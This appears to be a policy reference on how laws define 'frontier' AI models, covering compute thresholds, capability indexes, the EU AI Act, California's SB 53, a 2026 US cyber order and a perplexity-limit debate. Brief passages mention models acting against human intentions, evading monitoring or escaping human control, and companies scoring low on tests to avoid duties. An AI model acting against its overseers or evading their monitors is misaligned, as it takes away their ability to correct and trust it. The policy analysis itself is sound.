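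A long chain of proxies also creates a legal problem. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* warns that definitions based on proxies easily stop serving their purpose, because people start to optimize for the measure itself. A company that wants to avoid the rules has a reason to use slightly less compute than the threshold, though Heim and Koessler reply that, with a given method, less compute means a less capable model.

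The more serious objection is that methods change, so a newer model can outperform an older one that used more compute. Hooker notes that Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed the older Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. Compute also depends on the amount of training data. Llama-3 8B was trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon on about 3.5 trillion, so Falcon used roughly five times as much compute, rather than the 22 times that parameter counts alone would suggest. On a public leaderboard, the best scores of models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years.

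By the end of 2026, a rule based only on a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would not have covered some frontier models. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, drew attention to a recent statement by Anthropic that its frontier models had mostly used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and in many cases considerably less, including the compute for reinforcement learning. A reply pointed out that Anthropic was referring to most of the Claude models it released in 2026, so its largest might have used more. But Anthropic said the models it was referring to included some that had pushed the frontier of capabilities.

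Even the relative threshold might miss some frontier models. Grok 4 is the largest known training run, and a tenth of its compute is 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Models trained with "considerably less" than 10²⁶ FLOP could well fall below that.

Distillation also lets developers stay below a compute threshold. A company trains a large model, has it produce examples, and trains a small model on them. The small model gains much of the large model's ability, but training it may take a tiny fraction of the compute. Counting the compute used to produce the examples, as the AI Act's preamble suggests, helps only partly, because most of the compute went into training the large model. Fine-tuning someone else's model raises the same problem. It typically takes less than 1% of the original training compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

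Developers can also use compute after training, when the model answers, and this compute doesn't count towards a training threshold. A model can reason at length before it replies, produce many answers and choose the best, look things up, or read a whole book supplied with the question. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that improvements made after pre-training, including methods like these, can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would.

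Caputo considered what would happen if this became the main source of progress. Early in 2025, several companies had reportedly been disappointed by their latest large pre-training runs, and Caputo suggested that there might be a "pretraining frontier", a level of ability that more pre-training alone could not exceed. As chips became cheaper, many more companies would reach that level and compete to exceed it by other means. A compute threshold would cover all of these companies without identifying those that had moved ahead.

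Later evidence on Caputo's argument is mixed. Epoch AI still finds the training compute of leading language models growing about fivefold a year, so developers are still scaling up. But Anthropic's figures suggest that the amount of compute no longer identifies the most capable models, which was the part of Caputo's argument that mattered for law.

### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler accept most of these limits but argue that regulators should use a threshold only to decide which models need further scrutiny. A developer whose model exceeded the threshold would notify the regulator and test the model, and the results would determine which safeguards it needs. If the model proved harmless, the developer could drop the precautions. Other fields use rough measures in this way. The US Environmental Protection Agency, for instance, checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration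 before it carries out a full ecological risk assessment.

On this view, critics such as Hooker expect too much of a compute threshold. A crude threshold is acceptable if crossing it triggers only light duties, and better measures such as capability tests can determine when heavier duties apply. Heim and Koessler think the executive order and the AI Act mostly worked this way. The order required companies to submit reports. The AI Act presumes that general-purpose models above 10²⁵ FLOP pose systemic risk, but a developer can argue that its model does not.

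The reply works for harmless models above the threshold, since further testing can clear them, but not for dangerous models below it, which nobody is required to test. In 2024 that was a small worry because the most capable models were generally also among the largest. Heim and Koessler expected the link between size and capability to weaken gradually, and they wanted regulators to adjust the threshold as it did. If Anthropic's most capable models are now close to 10²⁶ FLOP or below it, a threshold set there misses some of the models it is meant to catch.

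A regulator can fix this by lowering the threshold, but that creates more work. Under Kumar and Manning's median forecast, moving it from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ would roughly triple the number of models covered at the end of 2026, from 24 to 77. That seems manageable if the first step is a short notification, but it would be much harder to justify if every developer had to carry out a full safety assessment. The other remedy is to keep the compute threshold and add performance as a second way for a model to qualify, as SB 1047's May text did.

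### Large models that are not language models

A threshold based only on training compute applies to any architecture. Neither the executive order's general threshold nor either version of SB 1047 required a model to handle text. A driving model trained for 57 million H100 chip-hours, at the speed in the Commission's example, would cross 10²⁶ FLOP, as would a chatbot.

Some video models may already be above the lower line. Epoch AI's list of models over 10²⁵ FLOP includes OpenAI's video generator Sora and two versions of Google DeepMind's Veo, but these entries are guesses. Meta had reported using slightly under 10²⁵ FLOP for its own video generator, Movie Gen. Epoch AI reasoned that Sora and Veo had probably used more because they produced better results and came from companies with ample chips. It searched for audio, biology and game-playing models above the line and found none, and it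 did not place any image generator there either.

A neutrally worded compute threshold still applies mostly to language models. Hooker found the same pattern in Epoch AI's data up to 2024, where notable vision, biology and image-generation models typically used far less compute than language models. A legislature could set a separate threshold for each kind of data, but it would have to justify each one, and developers could mix their training data to qualify for the most lenient. Heim and Koessler add that a separate threshold makes sense only in fields where more compute reliably brings more risk.

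Many products pass information through several models in sequence, and Hooker points out that policymakers had not said whether to add up the models' compute. A self-driving car with separate models for seeing the road and planning a route could be above or below a compute threshold, depending on whether their compute is counted together.

Training compute also doesn't measure how many different things a model can do. A legislature that wants to exclude a huge video generator or driving model has to add a separate criterion, as the European Union did when it applied its compute threshold only to general-purpose models. That criterion brings back some of the uncertainty that a numerical threshold was supposed to remove. In 2025, Kumar and Manning still thought it was unclear whether a video generator like Sora would count as general-purpose.

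## Can capability tests define the frontier?

Lawmakers use training compute as a stand-in for what a model can do. Capability tests are meant to measure this directly. The European Union has written a form of ranking models by overall score into law, the United States adopted a test for one dangerous ability in June 2026, and OpenAI proposed in November that shared limits be based on how accurately models predict text.

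### Ranking models by an overall score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A single benchmark makes a poor legal test because models improve until most leading ones score near the maximum. Understanding AI gives the history of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which random guessing scores 25%. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model cannot legitimately score much above 93%, and companies have stopped reporting MMLU scores. A 2020 law that defined the frontier as 80% on MMLU would long since have stopped separating the leading models from the rest.

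Indexes get around this by combining many benchmarks and adding harder ones over time. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index does it with a weighted average. The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, uses a statistical method that *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out, in work that Google DeepMind funded. The method comes from item response theory, which exam boards use to compare students who sat different papers. Each model has an ability, C. Each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α, for how sharply scores rise with ability:

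expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1. A model with an ability of 150 should score 50% on it, a model at 160 about 73%, and a model at 140 about 27%. Software searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known scores at once. Two models can be compared even if they share no benchmark, as long as other models link them. If models A and B both took an easy test, and B and C both took a hard one, B's results put A and C on the same scale.

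Epoch AI gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, a score of 154.0 on its capabilities index, with a confidence interval from 151.5 to 158.4. Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, which adds internal benchmarks, according to the online notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Scores from the two versions may not match exactly.

That interval would matter if a law covered every model within five points of Gemini 3 Pro. The cutoff would be 149 on the central estimate, but anywhere from 146.5 to 153.4 across the interval. On Anthropic's scale, OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 are only 6.5 points apart, so uncertainty of this size could determine whether a whole generation of models was covered. A fixed cutoff would avoid having to measure the leading model, but it would go out of date. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score had risen almost twice as fast since April 2024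 as in the two years before.

### The EU's "high-impact capabilities"

The EU's AI Act uses a relative test. Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI ...", which is close to the definition the UK government used for its 2023 summit. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model with such capabilities counts as a model with systemic risk, which brings extra duties. Regulators are to judge these capabilities with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies", including benchmarks, but the Act doesn't specify an index, which benchmarks to use, or how close a match must be.

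Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A model below that threshold can still qualify on its measured capabilities. The European Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel, based on factors such as benchmark results, model size and number of users.

Under Article 52, a developer has two weeks to notify the Commission, starting when its model crosses the threshold or when the developer learns that it will. To rebut the presumption, the developer can argue in the notification that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, it rejects them and the model keeps its classification.

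A rebuttal is most likely to succeed for a model that used a lot of compute inefficiently. A company might spend 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP on an old training method and end up far behind the leaders, and its benchmark results would be good evidence of that. More developers should be able to make this argument over time, because the threshold stays at 10²⁵ FLOP while "the most advanced" models improve, although the Commission can amend the threshold and add benchmarks to keep up.

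This arrangement handles capable models that used little compute better than the American 10²⁶ FLOP threshold did, because they still fall within the legal definition. But in practice somebody has to notice and test such a model, whereas a developer above 10²⁵ FLOP must come forward.

### Testing for one dangerous ability

A regulator worried about one kind of harm does not need an overall ranking of models. The Frontier Model Forum describes how a developer might test whether a model helps with biological weapons. Novices simulate the key steps of an attack, some with the model and some without, and the testers measure how much the model improves their success. Some developers also specify in advance what level of ability would pose an intolerable risk without enough safeguards.

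President Trump applied the idea to hacking in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which he signed on 2 June. The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA, 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. A model whose capabilities reach a set threshold is a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and others.

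The definition specifies no compute figure or architecture. Unlike every definition compared at the start of this reference, it also doesn't require generality. It defines "frontier" by a single skill, hacking. Read literally, the order would cover a narrow program that could only break into computers, if it did so well enough, and would exclude a model that could design a pandemic virus but was mediocre at hacking.

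The order also treats that skill as useful for defense. It directs officials to help organizations such as rural hospitals and community banks get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order presents AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack.

Developers take part voluntarily. While a model is still under development, they can ask the government whether it meets the definition. They can also give officials access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order says that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence, but TechTarget questioned how voluntary participation would be for companies that sell to federal agencies.

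CBS News reported on 10 September that the White House had finalised the framework that followed the order in August but had not released it. It was still unreleased on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI…* (Conner, 2026) listed which models it covers and who has access to it as unresolved. TechTarget expected the test to focus on models that can find and exploit software flaws on their own, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos. That is a reasonable guess from the order's wording, but outsiders don't know where the threshold is.

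### Measuring how well a model predicts text

Perplexity measures how much a piece of text surprises a model. The tester shows the model a text it has not seen in training and records the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation: take the negative natural logarithm of each probability and average the results. For N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N:

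log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

Log-perplexity is also called cross-entropy loss, or pretraining loss when the model has only been through pretraining. Suppose a text has three tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22. Their average, about 0.77, is the log-perplexity, and e raised to that power is the perplexity, about 2.15. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.15 equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1 and a log-perplexity of 0.

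Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed making this a common measure for the industry. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that the many techniques in modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from the simple process of training a model to predict a very large body of data. Predicting data is equivalent to compressing it, because a good predictor can store likely text in very few bits. On this view, the underlying progress is in prediction, and individual skills follow from it.

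OpenAI published measurements of its own models to support the case. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) describes results for 13 models on a fixed set of material from its codebase that OpenAI had held back from training. The summary site overfeed.news lists several of the figures in *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The last column below is calculated with the formula above.

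| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 2.5 |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | About 0.76 | 2.1 |
| Range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 |

Each of these seemingly small differences came with large changes in what the models could do. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, of the testing organisation METR, found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

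Pachocki wants developers to agree on common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and promise not to cross them until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that the proposal doesn't set the first limit. On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called more broadly for limits on how far AI may surpass people, with safeguards before each increase, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Faisal (2026) adds in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that those limits could loosen as confidence in safety techniques grows.

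Both proposals aim to slow development, and neither defines a frontier model. But a legislature could easily borrow the number and, for instance, cover every model with a log-perplexity below 0.8 on an official text. Unlike a compute threshold, this would reflect better algorithms and data as well as bigger training runs. It also has no ceiling of the kind that made MMLU useless, at least until models come close to the limit of how predictable the text is.

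### Anthropic's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December and published the company's loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training. But he sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 describes in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

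Pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, which comes later. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but Anthropic's overall capability score was 127 for GPT-4o and 142.5 for o1. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also a lower capability score, 137 compared with 149. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) points to an even wider gap of 22 points between GPT-4o and o3, which also had roughly the same loss.

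Kaplan's second objection is that developers could game the measure. At almost no cost, a company could change its training so that the loss looked worse but the finished model was just as able. The third objection is that a limit on pre-training would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of models acting against human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and says there is evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

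The first objection is the most damaging for a legal definition. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reads OpenAI's graph as showing little difference in pre-training between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, though GPT-5.2 is clearly more advanced. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov) measured the problem in open-weight reasoning models. Among models with the same perplexity, ECI scores still rose about half as fast as the best scores for open models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the finding carries over to the leading closed models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

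Comparing companies is also difficult because, as Mowshowitz points out, different tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, give different scores. In the example above, the model gave the whole text a probability of 0.1. If another tokenizer had cut the same text into two tokens and that probability had not changed, the log-perplexity would have been 1.15 instead of 0.77. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens removes this distortion. Scores still depend on the text chosen, though, and OpenAI's test set comes from code that its rivals presumably cannot see. Ivanov's result, however, was much the same whether the text was code, web pages or a mixture.

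Pachocki and Kaplan would presumably both reject a definition that used perplexity alone, which narrows their disagreement. Pachocki asked for "other measurements" from the start, and Kaplan wants to keep tracking loss alongside a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

### Could a model that produces no text take these tests?

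None of the definitions in the AI Act or the executive order requires a model to use language. But a regulator still has to measure the model, and most available tests consist of written questions, computer code or tasks with written instructions. For example, a regulator could not score a driving model on MMLU at all.

Adding driving benchmarks to an index like the ECI would not solve this, because the index can compare two models only if a chain of shared benchmarks connects them. Suppose driving models take only driving tests and language models take only written ones. Adding 50 points to the ability of every driving model and to the difficulty of every driving test would then leave the formula's predicted scores unchanged, so the data cannot show whether the best driving model ranks above or below Gemini.

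Connecting the groups could make the index less accurate. If a few chatbots took the driving tests and failed, the index would rate those tests as extremely hard and give any competent driving model an extremely high score for general ability. The formula assumes that one number can describe a model's ability across all the benchmarks. That is a fair approximation for models that can all attempt the same kinds of task, but not for chatbots and driving models.

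Perplexity is even more closely tied to language, since predicting text is the training goal that gives language models their name. The formula works for any sequence, but the results aren't comparable across different kinds of data. DNA has four letters, so a model that guessed at random would have a perplexity of 4. A DNA model with a perplexity of 3 might be remarkable or useless, and comparing it with GPT-4's 2.5 on computer code wouldn't show which. Perplexity also doesn't suit some text models, such as DiffusionGemma, which doesn't produce its tokens in order. For models of that type, researchers can usually calculate only an upper bound on perplexity.

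A hacking test also depends on something like language, because the model must work with software. This dependence does little harm, since a model that can't read or attack software in any form doesn't pose the danger the test is meant to detect. Even a model that wrote no English could pass if it produced the input that broke the program.

The novice experiment for biological weapons is more likely to mislead. It suits a chatbot that explains things to beginners. A protein model that returns sequences might be useless to a beginner but very useful to an expert, so a regulator that relied on this experiment could clear a dangerous model because beginners couldn't use its output.

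A definition that doesn't mention language can therefore still favor language models through the tests used to apply it, and one based on an overall ranking largely does. The AI Act partly addresses this in two ways. Its compute presumption applies to any general-purpose model, whatever the model produces. Annex XIII, which lists the factors for designation, also mentions separate thresholds for each modality and gives biological sequences as an example of an input or output. Someone would still have to set those thresholds, and a model that leads its own modality may be far less capable than a mid-ranking chatbot.

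If "frontier" means the most capable *general-purpose* models, written tests are a sensible way to look for them, because ordinary language is the easiest way to set a model thousands of different tasks. But written tests would miss a future model with broad abilities and no language, such as one that learned from video and acted through robots. Such a model could be tested in other ways. In the game-playing test ARC-AGI-3, for example, players choose actions and don't need to write an answer. Regulators would need many more tests like it before they could rank such a model.

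### Late results, missed abilities and secret criteria

Some precautions have to begin before a model is finished, so tests of the finished model come too late for them. Testing unfinished versions during training helps, and perplexity can be measured as soon as pre-training begins. The executive order accounts for models under development, the AI Act's deadline runs from when a developer learns that a model will cross the compute threshold, and SB 1047's May 2024 draft referred to the performance one could reasonably expect. Performance forecasts work best for measures that change smoothly, such as loss, and are much less reliable for a specific skill like writing a working exploit, which may appear suddenly.

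Testers may also miss some of a model's abilities. A model might fail with one set of instructions and succeed with better tools or more time, so a pass is stronger evidence than a fail. Sometimes the test is too easy to find the model's limit. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview could work on tasks for "at least" 16 hours, near the upper limit of what METR could measure without new tasks. Regulators can respond by giving testers the best tools, removing the model's refusals, and setting the legal threshold somewhat below the level that worries them. These measures seem sound, but they take time and require close access to the model.

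Developers normally try to score as high as they can on tests, but a legal threshold also gives them a reason to score low, because a high score brings duties. An overall index has some protection against this, because a company that held back on public benchmarks would look worse to its customers. Perplexity has almost none, as Kaplan's second objection suggests, because customers never see it. They don't see the results of a classified hacking test either.

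Because the criteria are secret, a developer can't check its own model against them, and outsiders can't tell whether the NSA treats two companies alike. The executive order lets officials share assessments with developers "as appropriate" and states that it creates no rights enforceable in court. In the EU, by contrast, a developer can argue its case to the Commission and challenge the decision before the EU's courts.

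The government could publish the standard for passing the test and still keep the tasks secret. OpenAI has published what its "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability means, and a government standard in similar terms wouldn't reveal any test questions. There are good reasons to keep the tasks secret. Developers could train on published tasks, which would make the scores meaningless, and a realistic hacking test might contain flaws that criminals could use. Secrecy is also less of a problem while the framework stays voluntary, because an unfair designation does limited damage.

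## How general must a frontier model be?

Unlike the American hacking test, California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act consider a model's size or rank only if the model is general. Their tests of generality determine whether a model that outperforms human specialists at a single job could count as a frontier model.

### Why tasks are hard to count

Generality is the range of distinct tasks a model can do competently. If we measure it by counting tasks, the result depends heavily on who draws up the list. For example, a system that translates between any two of ten languages handles 90 directions (10 × 9), which one examiner might count as 90 tasks and another as one.

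The differences between tasks matter more than their number, but there is no agreed way to measure those differences. Treating two tasks as distinct when learning the first doesn't help with the second works badly for language models. Their strength is that learning one thing helps with many others, so a model that generalised better would look narrower.

"Competently" also needs a defined standard. A chatbot will attempt almost any task, so its range depends on whether examiners compare it with an average adult or a professional. A capability index such as the ECI doesn't resolve this, because a single score gives little information about how broad a model's abilities are.

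A regulator could sample tasks from a list compiled for another purpose, such as a government's descriptions of what people in each occupation do. This would stop anyone from picking convenient tasks, but it would be expensive for a small company that only wanted to know whether a law applied to it.

The European Commission considered the problem in 2025 and decided that a precise list of tasks was not feasible. Its draft guidelines also called benchmarks "too immature" to classify models reliably, according to *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General Purpose AI Guidelines* by the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran. The final guidelines leave open the possibility of using benchmarks later.

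### California's test

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025, a year after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online collection of AI laws, sets three conditions for a foundation model, and a model must meet all of them:

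- "Trained on a broad data set." Broad is different from large. Ten million breast scans would be a huge data set but a narrow one.
- "Designed for generality of output." This depends on what the developer set out to make. It is unclear how it applies to an image generator, which can draw almost anything but always produces a picture.
- "Adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks." This concerns potential, so it seems to include tasks that the model could do only after further training.

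The Act doesn't define "broad", "generality" or "distinctive", and no part of the test mentions language. The drafters probably had language models in mind, since developers must publish a report for each new frontier model listing the languages the model supports. But the report must also list the kinds of output the model produces, which suggests the drafters expected some models to produce more than text.

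The generality test is likely to change more slowly than the compute threshold. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page lists three definitions that the department must review every year, with the first recommendations due by 1 January 2027. The list includes "frontier model", which contains the compute figure, but not "foundation model", which contains the generality test. The bill history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) shows that an earlier version would have let the state's Attorney General update the definition of "foundation model" periodically. Compute figures go out of date faster, but the generality test is much vaguer, and developers would benefit from official guidance on it.

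### The European test

Article 3(63) of the AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model in a single long sentence. Its parts do different work:

| Words of the Act | Effect |
|---|---|
| "trained with a large amount of data using self-supervision at scale" | An example, since the words "including where" introduce it. A model trained in another way can qualify. |
| "displays significant generality" | Requires breadth, without saying how much. |
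| "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks" | Requires the model to do many different things reasonably well. |
| "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market" | Treats a download, an online service and a physical copy alike. |
| "can be integrated into a variety of downstream systems or applications" | Requires that developers can build the model into different products. |
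| Exception for "research, development or prototyping activities" | Leaves out models used for these purposes before they reach the market. |

Self-supervision is training in which the data itself supplies the right answers, as in next-word prediction.

*Recital 97* of the Act's preamble (artificialintelligenceact.eu) says that the definition should rest on a model's "key functional characteristics", meaning what the model can do and not how its developer built it. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but left this definition unchanged, according to the marked-up copy in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

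SB 53's test of generality depends mainly on a model's data, purpose and potential, while the AI Act's depends on its performance. An all-purpose assistant trained on the whole web that does nothing competently would probably be a foundation model in California, but it would fail the European test. Now suppose a company trains a model on video just to play games, then discovers that it can also run a warehouse, operate office software and control robots. That model could pass the European test, but its developer could argue in California that it wasn't designed for generality.

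California's approach makes it easier for a developer to know its legal position before training starts. Europe's handles unexpected capabilities better, which seems more important in a law about the most advanced models, since people often find out what these models can do only after building them.

### The Commission's working rule

Developers still need some way to tell whether Article 3(63) covers their model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer a shortcut. A model is probably general-purpose if it meets both of these conditions:

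- its training compute exceeds 10²³ FLOP; and
- it can generate language, images from text, or video from text.

Language can be written or spoken, and computer code counts as text. The Commission approved the wording in July 2025 and adopted the guidelines in November. BioDiritto's summary of the November version, *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for providers* (2025), gives the same rule and the same kinds of narrow model as exceptions.

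The compute figure comes from the Act's preamble, which says that models with at least a billion parameters, trained by self-supervision on a large amount of data, should count as general. To turn this into a single number, the Commission estimated the training compute of eight models with roughly a billion parameters. The results ranged from 7.5 × 10²² to 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. Size and compute did not always match. A language model with only 600 million parameters came out above the line because its developer had trained it on 36 trillion tokens:

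6 × (6 × 10⁸) × (3.6 × 10¹³) ≈ 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP

The model with the most parameters, 3.8 billion, fell below the line because it had seen less than a tenth as much text.

The draft had proposed a threshold of 10²² FLOP, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), which compares the two versions. The Commission explained that several of its original examples below 10²³ FLOP were research models from universities and non-profits, which did not represent the models the law was meant for.

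Any plausible candidate for a frontier model will meet the compute condition in the Commission's shortcut. The threshold is 10²³ FLOP, a hundredth of the 10²⁵ at which the EU presumes systemic risk and a thousandth of California's 10²⁶. At the frontier, the shortcut therefore depends almost entirely on whether a model produces language, pictures or video.

The Commission includes language because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. It adds that "no other modality confers such a wide range of capabilities", which fits the leading models of late 2026 well. Its case for images and video is weaker. It concedes that models producing these usually have a narrower range, but argues that they suit many tasks because they can make a variety of pictures. Yet making an advertisement, a diagram or a storyboard could equally be called three uses of the same skill. The UK government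 took that view in 2023, when it left DALL·E 3 out of frontier AI for being too limited.

The rule still doesn't tie the category to large language models. A video generator meets it, and so does a speech model that never handles written text, whatever their architecture or training goal. The rule is also only a first indication. The European Commission says in its published answers to common questions that the rule is "not an absolute rule" and that the guidelines aren't binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the Act.

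### Exceptions in both directions

A model that meets the rule is not general-purpose if, exceptionally, it lacks generality or can't do a wide range of tasks. A model that fails the rule can still be general-purpose if its abilities are broad enough. The guidelines work through these examples:

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Meets the rule? | General-purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model trained on broad text | 10²⁴ | Yes | Probably |
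| Language model with few abilities | 10²² | No | No |
| Speech transcription | 10²⁴ | Yes | No |
| Speech generated from text | 10²⁴ | Yes | No |
| Increasing the resolution of images | 10²⁴ | Yes | No |
| Filling in missing parts of images | 10²⁴ | Yes | No |
| Music generated from text | 10²⁴ | Yes | No |
| Sound effects, with some poor-quality speech | 10²⁴ | Yes | No |
| Chess or video games | 10²⁴ | No | No |
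| Weather or physical systems | 10²⁴ | No | No |

The answers in the last column assume that each specialised model can do only its own job. A transcription model generates text and has more than enough compute, so the rule points towards classifying it as general-purpose. But it only writes down speech and can't answer a question or summarise a meeting, so it lacks the abilities that led the Commission to put language on the list. The weather model produces none of the listed outputs and does one kind of job, so it isn't general-purpose under either the rule or the underlying definition.

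In six of the nine excluded cases, the rule alone gives the wrong answer, and somebody has to correct it by looking at the model's range of tasks. These cases show that the rule can't replace judgement about what a model does. The Commission presumably chose them to illustrate the exception, so they don't show how often the rule fails in practice.

The image examples also fit the rule poorly. The rule mentions models that turn *text* into images, whereas a model that sharpens a photograph starts from an image. The guidelines treat it as meeting the rule because it generates images. The final answer is the same either way, but a developer relying on the exact wording might have expected the model to fail the rule.

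The guidelines give no example of a model that fails the rule but is still general-purpose. The most likely case is a small distilled model. For models without systemic risk, the Commission counts only the compute that directly updates the model's own parameters, and it never counts the compute used to train the teacher model. A developer could therefore produce a small language model with broad abilities using less than 10²³ FLOP. At the frontier, the exception would matter more for a model that has broad abilities but produces none of the listed outputs, such as the one that learned to run a warehouse by playing games. Its developer might not realise that the law applied, because the model would fail the rule.

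### How a narrow classifier works

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories. A breast-screening classifier might have two categories, "cancer suspected" and "not suspected". Its developers collect scans for which they already know the answer, for example from later biopsies, and training adjusts the weights until the model's answers match. Unlike in self-supervision, people have to supply the answers, and so they decide in advance what the model will learn to do. Germany's Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur) makes a similar contrast in *General-purpose AI models*, using a model that spots faulty components on a production line as its example of a specialised model.

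When the classifier receives a new scan, it calculates a score, z, for each category and converts the scores into probabilities:

probability of category i = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + … + e^(zₖ))

Suppose the scores are 1.2 for "cancer suspected" and 3.2 for "not suspected". The formula gives a probability of about 12% for cancer. The clinic then chooses a cutoff above which a doctor looks at the scan again. A cutoff of 5% will catch more cancers than one of 20%, but it will also alarm more healthy women.

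These fixed outputs limit what anyone can do with the model. If it is given a photograph of a dog, it will still return a probability of cancer. It can't explain its answer or write to the patient. To use it for another task, engineers have to replace its final layer and retrain it on new examples. They can often reuse the earlier layers, which detect edges and textures, but the result is usually another narrow model.

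Language models choose from fixed categories too. At each step, most of them apply the same formula to a vocabulary of tokens. But they add the chosen token to the text and choose again, so a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ possible sequences of ten tokens, compared with two possible answers from the screening model.

But a model with few possible outputs isn't necessarily narrow. A model that could answer "yes" or "no" to any question would be extremely general, and a user could extract an essay from it one question at a time. The screening model is narrow because both its question and its possible answers are fixed.

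### Better than specialists at one task

Medical classifiers can be very good. In January 2026, Gommers and colleagues published the full results of a Swedish randomised trial of AI-supported breast screening in *The Lancet*, with about 106,000 participants. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, while pairs of radiologists without it detected 73.8%, and the AI group had no more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but that difference was not statistically significant.

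The trial compared two ways of organising doctors, so it doesn't show that the software alone would beat a radiologist. Even a later version that could find every cancer without help would fail both statutory tests, though it would be the most advanced model in the world at an important task and a hospital could reasonably call it cutting-edge.

A model that outputs only a probability of cancer would not count as a frontier model under SB 53, even if it was trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its data set would be narrow, its developers would have designed it for one kind of output, and it would not adapt to a wide range of tasks. It would not count as a general-purpose model under the AI Act either, because it would do one task competently instead of many. It would also fail the Commission's working rule, which requires a model to generate language, images or video.

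This seems the right result. Patients need to know whether the software works on women like them, whether it suits the hospital's scanners, and who checks its mistakes. Those questions belong under medical device law rather than a law about models that might help build weapons or escape human control. The AI Act also has rules for high-risk AI inside products that EU safety law already covers, including medical devices. Those rules will apply from 2 August 2028, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

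### Classifiers that can do serious harm

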